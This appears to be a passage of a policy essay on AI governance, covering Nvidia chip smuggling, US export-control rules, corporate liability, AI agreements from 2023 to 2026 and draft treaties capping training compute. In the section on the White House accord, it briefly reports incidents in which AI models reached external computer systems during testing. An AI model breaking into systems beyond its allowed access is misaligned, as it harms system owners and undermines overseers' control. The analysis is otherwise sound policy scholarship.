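On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified to the US Senate's banking committee. He said that "regretfully" he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the law.

Huang blamed a long supply chain, saying that smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But when Nvidia staff went to inspect shipments, which can stay in boxes for months before installation, they got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to open every box. Nvidia's general counsel then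 put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

Huang has an interest in describing the chain as too complicated to follow, because any duty to follow it would fall mainly on Nvidia. Still, the episode shows that a manufacturer can ask to see its chips after a sale and stop supplying a buyer who refuses, as Nvidia did without having to prove a crime. But Nvidia could not recover the chips it had already delivered.

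### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

The US government's Entity List covers foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive specified American goods. Until September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company also applied to its branches in the same country, but not to its legally separate subsidiaries abroad unless officials listed them too. A listed company could create subsidiaries faster than officials could add them to the list.

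The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, replaced its earlier approach with an ownership test in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). Any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies would face the same restrictions as its owners.

The rule would add together the stakes of different listed companies, so it would cover a company owned 30% by one and 25% by another. It would also apply through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, the rule would restrict C even though the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter. A 49% stake would not trigger the restrictions, but the seller would have to treat it as a warning sign and investigate. Sellers would be liable even for honest mistakes, which would give them a strong reason to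 find out who owns their customers.

The 50% rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it in November 2025, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce. In December 2026 the rule therefore still existed but did not apply. No flaw in the rule forced the government to suspend it, and AI treaty drafters should expect members to trade away enforcement in the same way unless the treaty forbids it.

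The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because a separate rule requires sellers to get a licence before supplying them to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

 

*BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a summary of official guidance, dates this headquarters test to November 2023. The test applies wherever the customer is, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence just as its parent does (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

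### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy restricted American chips could still rent access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing, chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

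A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed added up across the data centre. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would take more than ten years to finish a training run of 10^26 operations.

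A customer could try to rent smaller amounts from many operators. The rule makes this harder within one network by counting linked data centres together, but unconnected operators may not know about each other's contracts. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned users. It does not cover data centres that use only Chinese chips.

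### Manus

A treaty that covers companies based on where they are headquartered can fail if a company moves its headquarters. Manus, a company founded by Chinese engineers, launched an AI agent in March 2025, moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer and cut most of its staff in China. In December 2025, the American company Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more.

China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal in January 2026 under its rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country during the review. In April China's planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

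The Chinese government still had power over the founders after the move to Singapore, because they were still Chinese citizens and had returned to China. A treaty member could use similar power to enforce a limit on training. But founders who stayed abroad would be much harder to reach, and a travel ban puts heavy pressure on people whom no court has convicted. China was also enforcing its own rules rather than an international one, as it was in He Jiankui's case.

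### Parent liability and ownership registers

European Union competition law addresses the problem of thinly funded subsidiaries. If a parent company owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the law presumes that the parent controls its conduct, and regulators can fine both. The parent can try to prove otherwise but rarely succeeds.

The EU's highest court extended this approach to dissolved companies in 2019. Several Finnish asphalt firms had taken part in a cartel, and their new owners had dissolved them and continued the business. The court held the owners liable for the damage because the same economic activity had continued under another name. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to developers.

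English law is more cautious. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the British mining company Vedanta over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The villagers had to show an arguable case that Vedanta had taken a sufficient part in managing the mine, because owning the subsidiary did not by itself make Vedanta responsible. A parent company may therefore lower its legal risk by not supervising its subsidiary, which is the wrong incentive for AI safety.

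Ownership registers help investigators find the people behind a shell company. Since 2016, Britain has required most companies to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or otherwise controls them. But in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access to such registers on privacy grounds, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. A treaty could require members to keep registers and share them with one another without publishing them.

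| Countermeasure | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control tests | New subsidiaries that no list names | Stakes just below the limit, control through loans or contracts, and headquarters that move |
| Parent liability | Thinly funded or dissolved units | Parents with no assets in a member state, and work given to independent contractors |
| Ownership registers | Shell companies with hidden owners | False entries, stand-in owners, and states that keep no register |
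| Jurisdiction over nationals | Managers and engineers who move abroad with the company | Foreign staff, changes of citizenship, and people whom no member can arrest |
| Controls on chips | New data centres that depend on suppliers in member states | Smuggled chips, chips already delivered, and chips made outside the treaty |

Of these measures, only chip controls can work without identifying the company behind a training run, which is why some draft treaties on advanced AI add chip monitoring. But all five would have little effect on a developer whose owners, staff, chips and customers were all in one state outside the treaty. A Chinese company training on Huawei's chips for Chinese users would be in that position if China did not join.

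## AI agreements adopted from 2023 to 2026 and whom they bind

No international agreement on AI adopted between 2023 and 2026 limits how much computation a developer may use in a training run. In most of these agreements, governments promised one another to cooperate, or companies made voluntary promises about their own models. Of the instruments below, only the EU's AI Act lets a public authority fine a developer. Two of the instruments, the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2026, are not international, but they cover many of the developers an international agreement would have to reach.

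| Date | Instrument | Who promised or owes the duty | Legal force | Enforcer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | 7 American companies, later 16 | None | None |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct, with a reporting framework since 2025 | Developers of advanced AI | None | The OECD publishes companies' reports; no penalty |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Political only | None |
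| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | None | None |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Companies and others that supply or use AI in the EU | Binding EU law | For general-purpose models, the European Commission; fines of up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention | States that ratify it | Binding on those states once in force | A conference of the parties; no penalty |
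| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Governments and international organisations | Political only | None |
| September 2026 | US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Political only | None |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 6 American companies | None | A White House task force follows progress; no stated penalty |

### The first promises, in 2023

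In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Eight more companies had joined by the end of that year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how far public evidence showed that they were keeping these promises. The average score was about half the available points. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company with a low score may have done the work without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot rely on a promise they have no way to check.

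The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Governments wrote the code but, like the UN Norms of 2003, it is addressed to companies. The G7, however, never claimed that companies had a legal duty to follow it, so they had little reason to oppose it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which developers answer the same questions about how they manage risk. It published the first reports, from about 20 organisations, that April. Companies face no penalty for giving vague answers or none.

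The Bletchley Declaration followed in November 2023, at a summit in Britain that the United States and China attended. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They did not say what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies made the most demanding promise of the period at the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

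Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risk below them. If the company could not do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise would cover a training run as well as a release.

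By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to a count by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only a draft and later missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

Publication is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check. Checking whether a company followed its framework is much harder, because the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published no safety information on it until several weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied it, and no court or regulator was responsible for settling the dispute.

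A company can also change its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This makes OpenAI's promise depend on the least careful developer, though it may be a sensible response to competition.

There is some evidence that companies do restrain themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI made that decision itself and could have decided otherwise without breaking any law against unsafe training.

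### The EU AI Act

On the day of the Seoul commitments, ministers from the EU's member states gave final approval to the AI Act. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly. The ministers could have adopted it over a minority's objections, because member states accept majority voting when they join the EU.

The Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Every such provider must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright, and most must also keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider that crosses this compute threshold does not have to stop, but it must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

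These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros, the maximum would be 1.5 billion euros, more than a thousand times what the French court could fine Lafarge for financing terrorism. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

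#### Foreign developers

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. This works because companies want access to that market. A developer can avoid the rules by staying out, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The European Commission also has little power over a company that trains a model in California and keeps it for its own use there, however dangerous the model is.

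Researchers disagree about how far the Act changes what companies do outside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) presents both sides. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only in Europe, because preparing documents is cheap compared with building the model. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, apply to the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code would tend to follow it worldwide.

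Iradukunda's argument is convincing for measures such as safety training, which alter the model. It is weaker for incident reports and risk assessments, which a company can prepare for a single regulator. The argument also depends on which companies sign the code. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

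Another critic, Leicht, doubts that the EU will use its powers. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act, and fining American developers would be politically risky. The Commission's powers were only four months old in December 2026, so there was no long enforcement record to weigh against this argument. The American pause in bribery enforcement shows that political pressure can stop a government from applying a sound law.

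Few governments have followed the EU's example. Schwab and colleagues examined rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none of the 19 other jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the evaluation bodies these governments had created lacked the power to act on their findings.

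### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The first ten signatories included Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU. The convention requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, and to provide remedies for violations.

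Article 3 treats public bodies and companies differently. Each state must apply the convention to AI activities by its public authorities, and by private parties acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The state specifies in a declaration whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change the declaration later.

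If a police force buys a facial recognition system from a private supplier, the convention applies in full to the police, and also to the supplier if it runs the system for them. If a supermarket buys the same system to watch its customers, one state might apply the convention's principles to the supermarket, while another might issue voluntary guidance and declare that this is enough.

#### How the negotiators reached Article 3

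The clause is a compromise between the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU. The United States is not a member of the Council of Europe but took part in the talks. It wanted the treaty to cover public bodies, and companies only where a state opted in. The Commission wanted it to cover both, as the AI Act does. Campaign groups warned in early 2024 against exempting companies, and negotiators settled on the declaration in March.

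The compromise kept the American government in the negotiations, and an agreement without it would not have covered most frontier developers. China did not take part. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven non-member states negotiated the text, five of them Latin American, and none were from Africa or from South, South-East or mainland East Asia.

#### What critics said

Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports criticisms of the treaty. Lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird pointed out that states only have to report on what they have done, and that there are no strict criteria for enforcement. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought that a treaty states opt into is not especially binding, but this is true of every treaty. The better objection is that a state can join this one and still decide how much the treaty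 will demand of its companies.

Article 3 obliges states to deal with risks from private use of AI, so Computer Weekly goes slightly too far when it says that the text does not explicitly cover such use. A government that did nothing about its companies would be in breach, but one that took modest measures would be hard to challenge. The draft article on crimes against humanity has the same weakness, since it calls for states to make companies liable only "where appropriate".

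The convention also excludes national defence entirely and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. A developer's military contracts could therefore fall outside the treaty even though the customer is a public authority. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions criticised the defence exclusion, according to the American Society of International Law.

The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By late 2025, more than a year after the first signatures, too few had done so. ASIL suggests that the European Court of Human Rights may draw on the convention when it interprets existing rights. This could help people who bring cases against states, but the court does not hear cases against companies.

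Ratification would change little for companies in the EU, because the European Commission intends to implement the convention through the AI Act. It would matter more in countries without such a law.

### New Delhi and the US-China talks

In February 2026, more than 80 governments and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi. It covers wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation, and places no legally binding duties on states or companies. Developers at the summit made separate voluntary promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

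During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese one says "AI". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the same two points and no further terms.

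*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that some experts still considered working groups important because they might keep problems from escalating. Rugaber and colleagues report that President Trump was less enthusiastic, saying a few days later, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

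The dialogue was due to continue in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries planned to share testing methods and create a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents. After Trump met Xi there, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed on the narrower point that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

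A promise about military decisions concerns the conduct of each state's own armed forces, so a breach would be directly attributable to the state. None of the published promises covers what a private developer may build. The incident channel still depends on companies, because a government can warn its counterpart about an accident in a private laboratory only if the laboratory reports it, and neither government's statement requires laboratories to do so.

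### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, days after Xi left Washington, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign. Despite its name, the accord is not limited to superhuman systems. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged.

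Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
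3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The instruction about breaking into systems was a response to incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached external systems during testing. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to stop training or withhold a model, so the Seoul commitments go further on this point.

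The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
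| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The last item is worded more weakly than the rest. The White House statement, as reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report two years later and still have met every deadline.

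#### What happens if a company defaults

The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that missed a deadline would probably face criticism from the task force and the press. It could face legal trouble under American laws against deceptive statements if it falsely told customers or investors that it had an auditor, but the penalty would be for the deception rather than for lacking an auditor.

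Experts quoted by Rugaber and colleagues disagreed about the approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust companies so much to police themselves when models had already been involved in hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, so compliance will not always be evidence that the accord changed anything.

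The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Until then, a later president could abandon the accord, and other governments have no right to demand compliance because it is not an agreement between states.

### Where companies have promised more than states

At the Seoul summit, companies promised not to build a model if they could not make it safe enough, but no government has promised to stop its companies from building such a model. The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

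One likely reason is that these promises constrain companies less. A company can rewrite its safety framework next year, while a state that joins a treaty has to follow the treaty's terms for leaving it, and other members can demand that it comply in the meantime. Vázquez predicts that states accept broad duties more readily when nobody can enforce them, and the same may therefore be true of companies.

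International law also treats promises by states differently from promises by companies. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though it had signed no treaty promising this. The rule covers states that intend to bind themselves. If the American or Chinese president publicly promised to prevent a certain kind of training run, other states could argue that the promise was binding, but they could not make that argument about a statement by OpenAI or Alibaba.

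National law can make a company's promises partly enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation. The companies had promised much the same thing at Seoul. Schwab and colleagues cite a prediction by Hodes that voluntary commitments will gradually become shared standards, and the California law is a good example. But a company still writes most of its own framework under the law, and a million dollars is a small sum for a frontier developer.

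Voluntary promises also leave out companies that decline to make them. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, although both made separate safety promises with 15 other Chinese companies in December 2024. A new developer starts with no commitments, whereas the EU's duties apply to it as soon as it sells a general-purpose model in Europe.

None of these instruments places a duty on an individual engineer. Under the AI Act, a person who supplies a model in their own name can be a provider, but an employee of a provider is not one. The Seoul signatories promised to assign internal roles and responsibilities for safety, and the White House Accord gives tasks to a team and a board committee. A manager who ignored a warning from that team might be fired but would not have broken either agreement.

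## Draft treaties and bills on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments have not agreed to limit the size of training runs, but researchers have drafted several treaties that would. The main drafts would all bind states, which would then have to control companies and researchers through national law. In the United States, a bill from September 2026 would punish companies and people directly, whether or not other countries did the same.

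### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

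Only states can join the treaty. Under Article I, each state promises not to develop superintelligence and "prohibits and prevents" its development by anyone within its jurisdiction. Because nobody knows which model would be the first to reach superintelligence, the other articles limit computing instead. Any unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The word "prevents" may impose a weaker duty than it seems to. In 2007 the International Court of Justice treated a similar duty, to prevent genocide, as one of due diligence. On that reading, a state might not be in breach if a company hid a training run from it. Drafters who want the state to be responsible for every run would have to say so in the text.

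| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 operations | Free |
| Chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor |

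The ban would cover training runs smaller than those used for the most advanced models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Companies could keep running models like it but could not use that much computation to train a successor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on clusters would affect organisations much more than hobbyists. Private owners would keep their chips, though some might have to move a small cluster into a larger facility and use it over the internet.

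If a French company plans a training run of 10^23 operations, France must report it beforehand to the agreement's technical body, with all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing at the facility. The company owes its duties to the French government, but it needs the approval of two foreign governments to train the model.

The United States and China also control the agreement as a whole. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which can act only by consensus, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them. International law lets a treaty set its own amendment rules, but under this one, every other state that joins consents in advance to whatever the two countries later decide.

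An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave power to a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which would have made most decisions by majority vote. The later version is easier for the United States and China to accept, and a limit on frontier training would fail without them. Other countries would have less reason to join the later version, apart from access to chips and fear of sanctions.

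The consensus rule also weakens inspections. Any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but both council members must approve it. The host must then grant access within 24 hours of the council's call. China could therefore block an inspection in Shenzhen, and the United States one in California. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to watch the other.

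### Researchers, whistleblowers and states outside the agreement

Limits on computing would not be enough alone, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in about four weeks, and their owner could keep that many without monitoring.

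Article VIII restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across many sites, and the design or manufacture of better AI chips. States must not assist prohibited research, for instance by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Research for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, remains allowed if it does not advance general capabilities. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second country to operate chips in a third, each of the three states must stop the part that happens on its territory.

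These restrictions apply to researchers through national law. Under Article IX, each state must have an agency that explains the rules to researchers and penalises people and organisations that break them. The penalties must be proportionate and severe enough to deter. Each state chooses their form, much as it does under the anti-corruption conventions, so an engineer could be imprisoned in one country for work that would lead to a fine in another.

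The list of prohibited research can also change. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body can change it immediately for thirty days without the council's approval. A criminal statute that automatically followed the list could therefore make lawful work an offence overnight. If the statute copied the list instead, it would fall out of date, as many national laws on nerve agents have. A state could avoid both problems by ordering a project to stop and prosecuting only people who ignored the order.

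American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking their job changes and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Governments could monitor that many people, but most would have committed no offence. The MIRI team concedes that a government could abuse such powers, but argues that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

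A footnote suggests that states might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher's deliberate attempt to develop superintelligence. The International Criminal Court's members would have to amend the Rome Statute to do this, and neither the United States nor China is a member. The need to prove intent would protect an engineer who thought the training run was ordinary product development. It would protect executives less, because many AI companies openly aim to build AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks.

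#### Whistleblowers

Article X protects whistleblowers but does not require anyone to report. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report a violation in good faith, and family members at risk because of the report. States must prevent retaliation, treat confidentiality agreements as void where they would block a report, and offer asylum. A state that mistreats a whistleblower breaches the agreement.

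A government that is hiding a training run has the strongest motive to retaliate against whistleblowers, and asylum helps only those who can leave the country. Article X also leaves unclear whether a government could prosecute whistleblowers for their own work on the run they reported. Many of the engineers with the best evidence would have taken part in the run, so an explicit promise of immunity would make it safer for them to come forward.

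#### Disputes and states outside the agreement

When one party suspects another of a violation, Article XI gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The consensus rule again lets the United States and China protect themselves.

States that stay out would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because parties would normally refuse to sell. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that any state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence may take "protective actions" to stop it. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, but the last resorts include sabotage by hacking and military attacks on AI hardware. The party must publish its reasons and stop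 once the threat has ended, and the council reviews the action.

A state outside the agreement has not consented to its terms. The MIRI draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments reject the use of force against a threat that is still developing, and the Charter prevails over any other treaty. The parties could promise not to retaliate against one another, but they could not remove an outside state's legal right to object. Article XII also lets a single party act before the council decides, so action under that article is the only sanction in the draft that the United States or China could not veto.

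### Three other treaty designs

Two years before the MIRI agreement, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10^24 operations. States would prohibit AI systems above that limit and regulate those above 10^21. The prohibition would cover possession and use as well as development. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit by mid-2025, many of which developers had released for anyone to download. A state that joined Miotti's treaty would therefore have to act against people who kept copies, as well as the companies that trained the models.

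Miotti's draft also requires civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous AI development and suspected breaches. This comes close to a direct obligation on companies, but the same paragraph requires each state to set up the reporting channel, so a developer would probably owe the duty under national law. The treaty has no court and leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting developers cross a compute threshold if their models pass audits. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine each model during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that the developer paused. Developers would also undergo audits of their security and management.

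This conditional treaty would allow more useful development than a ban, but it depends on tests that do not yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An institute might also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other governments would have to trust the American institute's judgment of American companies.

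In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that a new international organisation certify jurisdictions instead of companies. To be certified, a state would have to enforce international standards at home and, as Scholefield and colleagues explain, restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Developers would need a national licence to train models above a threshold, and cloud companies could refuse service to those without one.

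Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines, and American regulators restrict flights by airlines from countries with inadequate supervision. Under Trager's proposal, a careful developer in an uncertified country would lose foreign customers because of its government's failures, and so would have reason to lobby for better regulation. The threat would be much weaker against the United States, since other countries might be unwilling to give up American AI products.

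| Draft | What states must do | What developers face | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21 | National bans and regulation, and a duty to report dangers | Six months' notice |
| Trager and colleagues | Enforce international standards and limit trade with uncertified states | National licences, and lost markets if their state has no certification | Gives up its certification |
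| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit models above a threshold and stop dangerous projects | Audits and orders to pause | No exit terms |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban training above 10^24 operations, and monitor smaller runs and chip clusters | Inspection, prior approval and national penalties | Twelve months' notice and removal of AI hardware |

### What inspectors can observe

Drafters chose to address states partly because of what outsiders can check. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of power and give off heat. Chipmakers and sellers can report where the chips go. Scher and colleagues think that data centres equivalent to 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100.

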